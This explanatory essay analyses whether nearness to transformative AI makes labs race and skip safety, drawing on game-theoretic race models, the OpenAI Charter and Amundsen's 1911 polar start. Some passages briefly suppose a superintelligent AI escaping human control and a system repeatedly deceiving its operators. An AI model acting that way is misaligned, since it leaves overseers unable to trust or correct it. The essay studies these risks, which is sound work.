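# Rushing when transformative AI seems near: skipped safety and lost success

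## Why a goal that seems near might make a race more dangerous

Several companies are trying to build transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence whose effects on society would rival those of the Industrial Revolution. Some people who study these companies worry that once the competitors believe the goal is close, they will hurry, drop precautions, and perhaps destroy their own chance of reaching it, or everyone's. The same argument could apply to explorers, weapons scientists or doctors who think somebody else is about to get there first.

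People in the field mostly talk about two more specific goals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The companies competing to reach these goals are the frontier laboratories, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. A laboratory can do or skip safety work before pretraining or at any point afterwards.

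### The argument in four steps

1. The competitors believe that the goal is close.
2. The belief makes them hurry.
3. Their haste removes precautions.
4. The missing precautions cost them the goal.

The argument depends on how soon the competitors believe they can reach the goal, whether or not they are right. A company can ruin itself rushing towards something that is still thirty years away. But the people who set the schedule must hold the belief, and they must know roughly what they are racing towards, which is less clear with AGI than it sounds. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a newsletter article of September 2026, describes three different tests connected with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. A 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it by the ability to generate at least $100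 billion in profit. At the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra that September, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". By Brockman's measure, the competitors have reached AGI and kept racing, so AGI in that sense cannot have been the goal of the race. Any claim that the goal is near therefore has to specify the goal.

Nearness makes people hurry only if coming first is worth much more than coming second, and only if hurrying could change the order. A team with a lead of several years has little need to hurry, and a team that is hopelessly behind may give up. In AI, the main reason to expect a large prize for the winner is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, with little or no human involvement in its full form. OpenAI predicted in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that AI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes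 surprisingly quickly. A lead of a few months might then grow into one that no rival could close.

Some people may have a reason to rush even without a competitor. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that almost 1 per cent of the people alive die each year. Someone who expects superintelligence to cut that rate sharply, and who puts living people well ahead of future generations, has a reason to hurry.

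Here, a precaution is a test, safeguard, spare margin or delay that lowers the chance of disaster but slows work down. A team in a hurry can hire more people, spend more money or leave out features instead of cutting precautions. The third step holds where precautions are the easiest thing to cut and safety does trade off against progress. OpenAI disputed this trade-off. It called treating safety and capability separately a false dichotomy, and reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Yet in the same passage OpenAI wanted safety to progress faster relative to capability, which suggests that the two don't always advance together.

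The last step of the argument is the hardest to establish. Teams often skip precautions without consequence, which is partly why they skip them. The argument holds only if the skipped precaution would have prevented the failure, and if the failure is bad enough to rule out reaching the goal later.

### Bostrom's race dynamic

Bostrom had set out an early version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, he described a "race dynamic" that might arise when several projects are close to building AI and the first to finish will gain a great deal. All of them then sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom suggested modelling a team's performance as its capability, which includes luck, minus a penalty for its safety precautions, so that of two equally capable teams, the one that takes fewer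 precautions performs better.

Taken literally, this would give nobody a reason to take any precautions, with or without a rival. A note in *Superintelligence 28* corrects this by pointing out that the winner also has to live with the result. If a team takes no precautions, the world it wins may be worth nothing, so it would often do better to accept a smaller chance of winning a more valuable one. In many models, a race therefore leads to some safety, but less than one would want.

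The repair creates a problem for the four steps. Competitors who could foresee the fourth step would have good reason to stop at the second. So the argument works only if they misjudge the danger, or if they think losing to a rival would be about as bad as a disaster. The latter is more worrying because a laboratory convinced that its rival will ruin the world has little to lose by taking the risk, and better information about the danger would not change that.

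The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in comments that appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality. Customers may reward careful companies, many AI researchers may care about safety for its own sake, and an AI that works closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful at all. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to keep at least some precautions, presumably the ones customers would notice were missing. Brundage also observed that many of Bostrom's proposals assume that AI will be fairly easy to improve once the work is under way. If progress is instead slow and incremental, there may be no final stretch in which developers rush.

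### What nearness adds to competition

The argument about nearness is easy to confuse with the more general claim that competition lowers safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the general claim formally. In the model, each team has an incentive to finish first, by skimping on precautions if necessary, and more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger. This could be true even if the goal were fifty years away. Supporting the general claim requires comparing a race with no race, while supporting the argument about nearness requires comparing the same competitors when they think the goal is far away and when they think it is close.

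The simplest reason a near goal might make a race more dangerous is that a team that loses a month near the end doesn't have years to make it up, as it would early in a long contest. Bostrom added that some safety work may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can do it in advance. He imagined a control method that takes six more months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is fully functional. In a tight race, a team that stops for those six months might lose the lead to a less careful developer. Safeguards that make a system worse create the same problem. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can run the safe one and stay ahead. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

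In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that people doing safety work in the final stretch before AGI would face a severe time crunch. Money would not solve this, because ten times as many staff do not make everything happen ten times faster. Conceptual research may take years, as may persuading other experts of a counterintuitive result or building and debugging the tools that a safe design needs. Byrnes also expected delay to become harder as AGI approaches, because many powerful actors would see a sprint to AGI as feasible. If so, a goal that seems near would draw in new competitors as well as hurry the existing ones.

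None of this evidence is empirical. Bostrom and Byrnes reasoned from how such a project would probably go, and their reasoning depends on the assumptions that important safety work must come late and that many competitors will be in the race when it does.

### The OpenAI Charter and its promise to stop

OpenAI, one of the competitors, wrote in its 2018 Charter that it feared late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

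The promise runs counter to the argument's second step because it makes perceived nearness, stated as a probability and a date, a reason to stand aside rather than race. Two careful teams a year from the finish would indeed have more time for safety if one joined the other.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter is narrower than it first looks. The Charter names no outside judge to decide which projects are safety-conscious, which of them is ahead, or what their odds of success are. The promise does not apply when OpenAI is ahead, and it is hard to see how it would apply if OpenAI and a rival were tied. It also does not cover a careless rival, which is the competitor a worried laboratory would most want to beat.

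OpenAI still had the clause on its website in June 2026, and Tech Trenches reported in September that the Charter's definition of AGI was also still in place. By then, OpenAI had published a newer set of principles, *Our principles*, in which its chief executive, Altman (2026), neither repeated nor withdrew the promise to stop competing. He expected "periods" in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to sufficiently solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old clause in one respect, because the other party does not have to be ahead. But it includes no probability or date, and it does not commit anyone to stand down. The German technology site heise, in *OpenAI redefines its mission*, noted that the focus had shifted away from the long-term risks emphasized in 2018.

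The text remains in place, but its practical force is doubtful. In September 2026, Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* described OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, as racing to release ever more powerful models.

### Three ways to lose

A competitor that skips safety work could lose the goal in several ways, some much worse than others. In the mildest case, it ruins only its own attempt, because the system does not work or an accident leaves it without the money or people to continue. Its rivals carry on, and one of them may still succeed. In another case, the attempt could have continued, but regulators forbid it, funders withdraw, or rivals find a way to block it. This loss depends as much on how other people react as on the failure itself, and they may relent later. In the worst case, the harm ends everyone's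 chance. With superintelligence, for example, an AI could escape human control and leave nobody able to try again.

A company's incentive to be careful depends on who its failure would harm. If the company would bear all the harm itself, it has a selfish reason to be careful, whatever its rivals do. If the harm would fall on everyone, self-interest restrains the company much less, because it weighs only its own share of the harm against the full prize of winning. The concern that a near goal makes a race more dangerous is therefore most serious for failures that would harm everyone, which have no precedents to study.

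A competitor can also lose by being careful. If it stops to run tests and a rival passes it, it loses its chance of success in a race where the winner takes everything. When OpenAI called for shared safety standards on 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, one reason it gave was that its own pause in training that September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. A company has an interest in saying this, but it is also what we would expect from the second step of the argument.

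### The case for the opposite effect

A goal that seems near might instead make competitors more careful. While a technology is remote, its dangers are speculative, and it is hard to justify spending a year on them. As it gets closer, tests start to show real failures, and staff can see what a mistake would do. Governments and the public also start to take notice. OpenAI claimed to be following this pattern. It wrote that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" in creating and deploying its systems as they got closer to AGI, and that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. According to Anews, OpenAI said in a November 2026 statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

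Byrnes granted that safety researchers working shortly before AGI arrives will understand it better than anyone does now, and will probably have test results from early versions, but he denied that this is enough. A researcher can watch a system repeatedly deceive its operators and still have no idea how to fix it, or may try a fix that hides the fault while making it worse. If the design has to be abandoned, there will be no time to start again.

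Experience can also make developers less cautious. Altman recalled that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and called this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. A team that has taken several precautions against dangers that never appeared may well skip the next precaution, believing that it has learned from experience.

Both hypotheses can be true of the same people. A laboratory may see the danger more clearly than ever but have less freedom to act on it. Murgia reported that Anthropic cited pressure from competitors when it loosened a pledge to halt or withhold models it could not make safe. Statements of concern therefore do little to decide between the hypotheses. A better test is whether a competitor that sees the danger gives up time, money or its place in the race.

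### What to ask of a case

To test the argument on a real race, we need to know whether the goal was near, whether a rival was near, whether the competitors skipped safety steps because they were rushing, what they lost, and whether they could try again.

How near the competitors believed the goal was at the time may differ from how far they actually had to go. They may also have been wrong about their rival, who could have been years behind or have dropped out without anyone noticing. Only their beliefs can explain why they hurried, but whether they needed to hurry depends on the facts.

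It is usually hardest to establish whether haste caused the omission. People also skip precautions because they are ignorant, short of money or used to getting away with it, so the existence of a deadline proves little. The best evidence is that a team dropped a precaution it had planned or previously taken, and gave the schedule as the reason. Failures lead to inquiries that produce documents, while teams that rush and succeed leave far fewer, so the record will tend to make haste look worse than it was.

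The loss may be a life, a vehicle, a company or a whole line of research, and those who hurried may not be the ones who suffer it. A team that loses a year and then reaches the goal was harmed by its haste, perhaps badly, but it kept its chance to succeed. A case supports the full argument only if the second attempt never came, or came too late to matter.

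## What game theory says about racing close to the finish

Whether a competitor gains by dropping a precaution depends partly on what its rivals do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be terrible for everyone in it, so sensible teams might race into a disaster that none of them wants.

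### Capability minus safety

In the model that Armstrong and colleagues first circulated in 2013, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70 per cent of the time and causes a disaster the other 30 per cent.

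Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. When µ is large, the gap between the teams' capabilities is usually too large to close by skipping safety precautions. When µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal, and in the only equilibrium they take no precautions.

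Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows any capability, even its own. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about half a percentage point, because such a small advantage matters only when the two capabilities are almost equal. But the team now causes a disaster in 1 per cent of the races it wins, which lowers its chance of success by about half a percentage point. The two effects cancel, so both teams stay at total safety and the risk of disaster is 0. In general, with n teams and enmity e, each team's safety is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

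In the next case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team will probably lose unless it cuts its safety, and low safety hurts it only if it wins. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. (The general rule is capability divided by en − e + 1, again up to 1.) This halves the range of the teams' scores, so a team that cuts its safety slightly is twice as likely to overtake its rival as before. The stronger team still wins. Its capability is the higher of two random values between 0 and 2, which averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

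If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. Its rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2, and at an enmity of 1, even a small chance of success is better than losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3. The rival would then have to drop every precaution to draw level, and winning that way would guarantee a disaster. The leader's safety therefore equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to 1, so two teams that are exactly level take no precautions. In one race out of four, the gap is larger than 1 and the leader can take every precaution. Over all possible gaps, the leader's safety averages 7/12, which leaves a 5/12 risk of disaster, or about 42 per cent.

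Putting other numbers into the same formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

### How nearness could enter a model with no clock

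In this model, each team chooses its level of safety once and the goal never gets closer, so any link between nearness and risk is an inference. The most plausible link is information. Armstrong and colleagues remarked in 2013 that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there, so they were effectively ignorant of their own capability. Teams close to the goal should know much more about where they stand. In the main example, that knowledge would raise the risk from 0 to 42 per cent with no change in the teams' ability or hostility. The risk also depends on what they learn, since a leader that discovers it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

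Nearness might also affect risk by changing µ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets µ as how hard transformative AI is to build relative to how hard it is to make fully safe. If a team has nearly finished the capability work but still has most of the safety work to do, µ is in effect smaller for the rest of the race, and the risk is higher whatever the teams know.

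Economists studied races between firms long before anyone applied such models to AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) place Harris and Vickers (1987) among the models in which firms respond to their rivals' progress, leapfrog one another and become discouraged when they fall behind. If laggards get discouraged, we would expect effort to be most intense when rivals are nearly level, which is also when the leader in Armstrong's model can take the fewest safety precautions without losing the race.

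### Counting the steps that are left

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that explicitly includes the distance to the goal. Researchers based a 2026 laboratory experiment on it. In the model, a team needs W steps to reach the goal. It can earn an ordinary gain, b, in each round along the way, and the first team to finish wins a much larger prize, B. Teams that finish together share the prize.

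A safe team loses a small amount in each round and completes one step. An unsafe team avoids this loss and moves s times as fast, so it finishes the W steps in W/s rounds. But it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and if someone discovers that it is being unsafe, it loses its ordinary gain for that round. Some teams are always safe, some are never safe, and others start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

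Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams and checked which strategies became common. The teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, whereas teams in Armstrong's model calculate the best move.

Nearness encourages racing because the prize per step, B/W, grows relative to the ordinary gain per step, b, as the number of steps left, W, falls. In the main example, the prize B is 10,000 and the ordinary gain is 4. With 100 steps left, the prize is worth 100 per step, or 25 times the ordinary gain, so arriving first is almost all that matters. With a million steps left, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and teams do better to focus on ordinary gains. The prize per step equals the ordinary gain when 2,500 steps are left.

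Han and colleagues set the risk of a setback at 60 per cent and changed only the number of steps to the goal. Unsafe teams took over when the goal was near, and safe and conditionally safe teams took over when it was far away. This shows that the argument about nearness is coherent, though we can't tell from simulated teams whether real ones behave this way.

### The two thresholds

When the goal is near, we can ignore ordinary gains and costs. Two safe teams each get half the prize over W rounds, or B/2W per round. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast and each get sB/2W per round, provided they avoid a setback. If p is the probability of a setback, the teams are better off when both are safe if

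1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s.

This threshold shows what is best for the teams together. To find out which behaviour spreads, imagine a team that is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which makes three halves in total, multiplied by its speed and its chance of avoiding a setback. Safety spreads if

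1/2 > (3/2)s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For teams that can work 1.5 times as fast by cutting corners, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. They divide the possible risks into three zones:

- Above 0.78, in the "compliance zone", a setback is so likely that teams choose safety without any regulation.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, in the "dilemma zone", the teams would all be better off safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation helps here.
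- Below 0.33, in the "innovation zone", unsafe development spreads and also earns the teams more on average.

With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. The lower threshold stays the same.

### When the model favours taking risks

Han and colleagues count only what the competitors earn, and by that measure it would be a mistake to slow the teams down in the innovation zone. At a 30 per cent risk of a setback, for example, two unsafe teams earn 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as much as two safe ones. They also tried a version in which a setback harms the rival, but the thresholds near the goal did not move, because a safe team racing an unsafe one had no prize to lose anyway. Neither version includes harm to people outside the race. If a setback were a disaster that affected everyone, a 5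 per cent gain for two companies could not justify a 30 per cent chance of it.

Han and colleagues also found cases far from the goal where they thought regulators should encourage risk. With their figures for gains and costs, and with nobody monitoring the teams, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones until the risk of a setback reaches 50 per cent. Yet conditionally safe teams start to displace unsafe ones at 25 per cent. Between those two levels of risk, teams seem to choose safety even though they would earn more if both were unsafe.

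The 25 per cent figure depends on a doubtful entry in the payoff table. A conditionally safe team that meets an unsafe one becomes unsafe too after a single round, but the table leaves out its risk of a setback. Including that risk would raise the figure to 50 per cent and eliminate the excess caution in this case. Teams might still be too careful if regulators often caught unsafe ones.

Every team in the model also faces the same fixed distance to the goal. Han and colleagues noted that talk about how close AGI is might strongly influence a race, but left this for later work. To apply their result to perceived nearness, we have to assume that teams respond to the distance they think remains as they would to the true distance.

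### Racing for a prize with negative value

In Armstrong's model, teams never race if they expect the result to be worse than having no AI, because the worst possible outcome is a disaster worth 0. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though the expected value of achieving it is negative.

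In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda said firms race "because other firms are racing." A firm that withdraws gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part. Competitors can therefore all foresee the disaster and still have no individual reason to stop.

Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With only a few firms, more money can make the race safer because they can afford safety as well as speed. How near AGI is doesn't directly affect this, but if Byrnes is right that a sprint to AGI would attract new competitors, nearness could push the market past the critical size.

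In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) likewise concludes that the race can stop only if the firms themselves bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Liability seems hard to enforce after a catastrophe that left no courts, so the firms would presumably have to pay beforehand, through insurance or a bond.

### When danger makes rivals slow down

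Fudenberg and Koh's model gives formal support to the opposite hypothesis, that competitors become more careful as the danger grows. In the model, two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When it is high, pacing replaces racing as an equilibrium, and evenly matched firms slow to the speed of safety research. In between, either can happen, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

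Suppose that profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms went at full speed, and that safety advances half as fast. Slowing down to match safety would then reduce growth by 10 percentage points. The two firms together would be better off slowing down if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above roughly 10 per cent. The risk may have to be higher still before each firm would choose to cooperate.

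Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because the longer a firm can hide a new system, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but the teams in their model choose once and can never respond to one another. In a long contest, visible progress helps because rivals can see cheating and retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and adding one would probably weaken this protection, since a firm that expects to win next month has little reason to fear what its rival will do next year.

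### The price of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between racing and acting together. His model covers the "takeoff period", from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent.

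Gan's explanation uses a "hurdle", the smallest reduction in danger for which a laboratory will accept a month's delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the period. If the laboratories acted as one, impatience alone would set the hurdle, at 0.25 percentage points a month. A laboratory acting separately bears only a third of the danger it adds, which raises its hurdle to 0.75. The contest for first place must raise the hurdle to 8.3 for the laboratory to race at the assumed speed. The laboratory would then refuse many delays that its owners would want if nobody else were competing.

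These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the rivalry until racing laboratories behaved accordingly. He therefore calculated how strong the rivalry would have to be to explain the speed of the race, rather than predicting that speed. He also assumed that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability grows fastest. Each laboratory must choose a fixed share of its computing power for research, so the model can't show anyone speeding up in those months.

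Gan finds that when one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They told the Harris School of Public Policy that if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Both results depend on how the firms divide the prize, but both suggest that one laboratory's restraint can slow its rivals.

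### What a single careful developer would do

Without a rival, a developer could wait as long as the extra safety was worth the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long that would be, counting only the interests of people alive today. He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

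Waiting for a safer system is also an option, and its value can be roughly calculated. Someone who expects to live another 40 years has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in a given year. If launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of failure, a year's delay lowers that person's chance of living to see a successful launch by 2 percentage points (2.5 per cent of 80 per cent). The delay is worthwhile if a year of safety work would reduce the risk by more than that. In Bostrom's fuller calculations, the best delay is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. People who value the distant future less should generally wait longer, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that they are impatient for it.

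The best time to wait depends on when safety work achieves the most. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI exists, while researchers must study weaker systems and guess at the final design. Once they have a system capable of AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He then expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. For many values of risk and progress, he advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases, he would even speed up the earlier work to start the more productive period sooner.

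A race would discourage this pause, since a developer that stopped to test could lose its lead. Bostrom thinks people may have more deliberate control over the pause than over the years before it, because company leaders and policymakers may by then be focused on deploying the system well. The race models give a reason to doubt this, at least when the race is close.

His calculation also depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom told readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online that he would not argue that it is correct to consider only existing people. Including future generations would give much more weight to avoiding extinction. Haggstrom read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and, in *Full speed ahead*, called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His objection seems strongest against the 97 per cent figure. The case for a pause after the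 system is built does not depend on such a high tolerance for risk.

A pause can also backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could jump ahead dangerously once it ends. And if the danger comes from systems already in use, Gan's equations show that going slowly can increase the danger by prolonging people's exposure.

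### Does safety always cost speed?

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety directly from a team's score, and Han and colleagues make every unsafe team faster, so neither model allows for OpenAI's claim that work on safety and capability can go together. Gan allows for it a little by assuming that half of the normal rate of safety learning requires no computing power of its own. In his model, a laboratory that slows down by halving the share of its computing power that goes to research extends the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22.1, because its total computing power keeps growing.

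Even a small delay from safety precautions can decide a race if the winner takes everything. In Han's model, a team that cuts corners beats every safe rival to the whole prize even if it is only 1 per cent faster. With that advantage, the teams would do better collectively if they all acted safely at almost any risk of a setback, yet unsafe behaviour spreads whenever the risk is below about 67 per cent. Reducing the delay therefore helps less than it appears to, unless it is eliminated or the prize becomes easier to share.

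The timing of safety work also matters. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Early work protects all the systems that follow, and a team can do it while its rivals are still far from the finish. Bostrom's forecast suggests that early work can't replace testing the finished system, but it could leave less to do when a month's delay matters most. Requiring more safety work is not enough on its own in Gan's model. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still choose its own speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent, still far above the 4.1 per cent under a common rule.

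### Do competitors know the risk?

The teams in both Armstrong's and Han's models know exactly how dangerous each choice is. Real developers don't, so they could misjudge which zone they are in. If a laboratory believes the risk of a setback is 20 per cent when it is actually 60 per cent, it will think that cutting corners is good for everyone. When competitors disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one has the least reason to slow down, and the others must decide whether to keep up with it.

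Tests can correct some of these errors. Bostrom models a developer that does not know whether its system carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, a 99 per cent risk or something in between. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, and the developer tests again whenever safety work has cut that risk by another fifth. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue safety work if it fails. This is better than any fixed delay, but a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would still pass a test four times out of five. The plan also works only if the developer is willing to delay the launch after a failure, and a close rival makes that harder.

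### Does the prize go to one winner?

If losers can share in the winner's success, they have less reason to take risks to prevent it. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to Armstrong's model, under which the winner must give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half its profits, and the firms regard the donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. In the example of two fully informed teams, this lowers the risk of disaster from 42 to 28 per cent. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by signing the agreement, particularly when the race is dangerous. Enforcing it is difficult, however, because a company that had just built transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

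Coming second can even be an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy AI too early when the first to arrive has an advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, and too few may then enter the market. A laboratory that can cheaply copy a competitor's system has a reason to let the competitor take the first risk, but only if it believes it could still catch up afterwards. Recursive self-improvement might prevent it from catching up.

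## Amundsen's early start for the South Pole, 1911

In Han's model, a team that cuts corners and suffers a setback loses everything it has earned. In September 1911, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen set off for the South Pole too early in the year and had to retreat, but he still got there first.

Amundsen had planned to go to the North Pole. When he learned that Frederick Cook and Robert Peary each claimed to have reached it, he secretly changed his destination to the South Pole, where a British expedition under Captain Robert Falcon Scott was also heading. By early 1911, the Norwegians had built a base called Framheim on the Barrier, the ice shelf across their route south. Scott's base was about 400 miles to the west. Both parties then had to wait through the dark Antarctic winter, and neither could find out what the other was doing.

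Amundsen felt that he faced financial and social ruin unless he reached the Pole before Scott (Lantz, 2020, *The “terra firma” anecdote*).

### The start on 8 September

*The End of the Winter*, a chapter of Amundsen's 1912 book about the expedition, describes the weeks before the start. His men had packed the sledges by 22 August, and the sun returned two days later. Amundsen meant to wait for milder weather, but the temperature kept falling back to about −50°C. Every day the men wondered aloud how far Scott had got. One would say that it was still much too cold for Scott's ponies, and another would answer that it might be warmer where Scott was. Amundsen admitted that the uncertainty bothered him a great deal.

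Amundsen had heard the objection that they could lose much by starting too early, but he gave it little weight. He reasoned that they only had to turn back if it proved too cold, so he "could not see there was any risk".

On 6 September, the temperature rose to −29°C, and the next day it reached −22°C. Amundsen thought this was the change he had been waiting for. On 8 September, he left with seven men and about 90 dogs. The cook, Adolf Lindström, stayed behind. He had begged them to wait one more day, but only because he thought it unlucky to start a journey on a Friday.

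Amundsen partly kept to his precaution, waiting for milder weather as he had planned but accepting two days of it as enough.

### Was he afraid of the motor sledges?

A popular explanation for the early start is that Amundsen feared Scott's motor sledges, tracked vehicles designed to haul loads over snow. He could have known about them. According to *What went wrong with Scott’s Antarctic motor sledges?* (Alp, 2025), Scott announced them in a public fundraising prospectus in 1909.

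The explanation goes back to Roland Huntford's 1979 joint biography of Scott and Amundsen. On 4 February 1911, Scott's ship called at the Norwegians' bay without Scott on board. In Huntford's account, Amundsen asked how the motor sledges were doing, and Lieutenant Victor Campbell replied that one of them was "already on terra firma". Campbell wanted him to think it had crossed the Barrier, but it was at the bottom of the sea. Huntford believed the trick worked and that worry about the motor sledges made Amundsen set out too soon.

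May (2015), in *‘Terra firma’*, called this a myth and argued that Amundsen's journal shows he did not consider the motor sledges a threat. Lantz later found an earlier version of the story in a 1961 book by Tryggve Gran, a Norwegian member of Scott's expedition. In Gran's version, Campbell claimed that the sledges were well on their way across the Barrier. Lantz concluded that Campbell did try to deceive Amundsen, but Gran's account is weak evidence for this because he was not present for the conversation and published his version 50 years later.

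Lantz agrees with May that Campbell's lie, if he told it, probably made no difference. The captain of Amundsen's ship wrote in his diary that the British had lost one of their motor sledges through thin sea ice. Amundsen travelled on the Barrier later that month and came away highly sceptical that motors would be any use there. He never gave them as a reason for any part of his plan. His account of his men trying to guess Scott's progress has them talking about ponies, which also seems to suggest that motors were not their main concern.

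Scott's motor sledges were barely a threat to Amundsen. One of the three sank during unloading, and the wooden rollers on the other two were breaking up within days of landing. Alp quotes Scott as writing in September 1911, "I do not count on the motors". The two remaining sledges set out on 24 October and contributed little to the journey.

Scott was still weeks from leaving. In mid-September, he presented his men with a final plan for a 144-day journey, then spent two weeks in the mountains to the west, looking at glaciers and taking photographs. His main party started on 1 November, nearly eight weeks after Amundsen's first attempt.

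Amundsen feared losing to Scott, but he also hated waiting and hoped the temperature would improve as he travelled inland. He may also have had a deadline unrelated to Scott. According to Antarctic Guide's *Roald Engelbreth Gravning Amundsen*, the Norwegians had forgotten to bring the 1912 almanac, so they had to reach the Pole before the end of 1911 to be able to fix their position there. The journey eventually took eight weeks, so that deadline would explain some urgency but hardly a start in early September.

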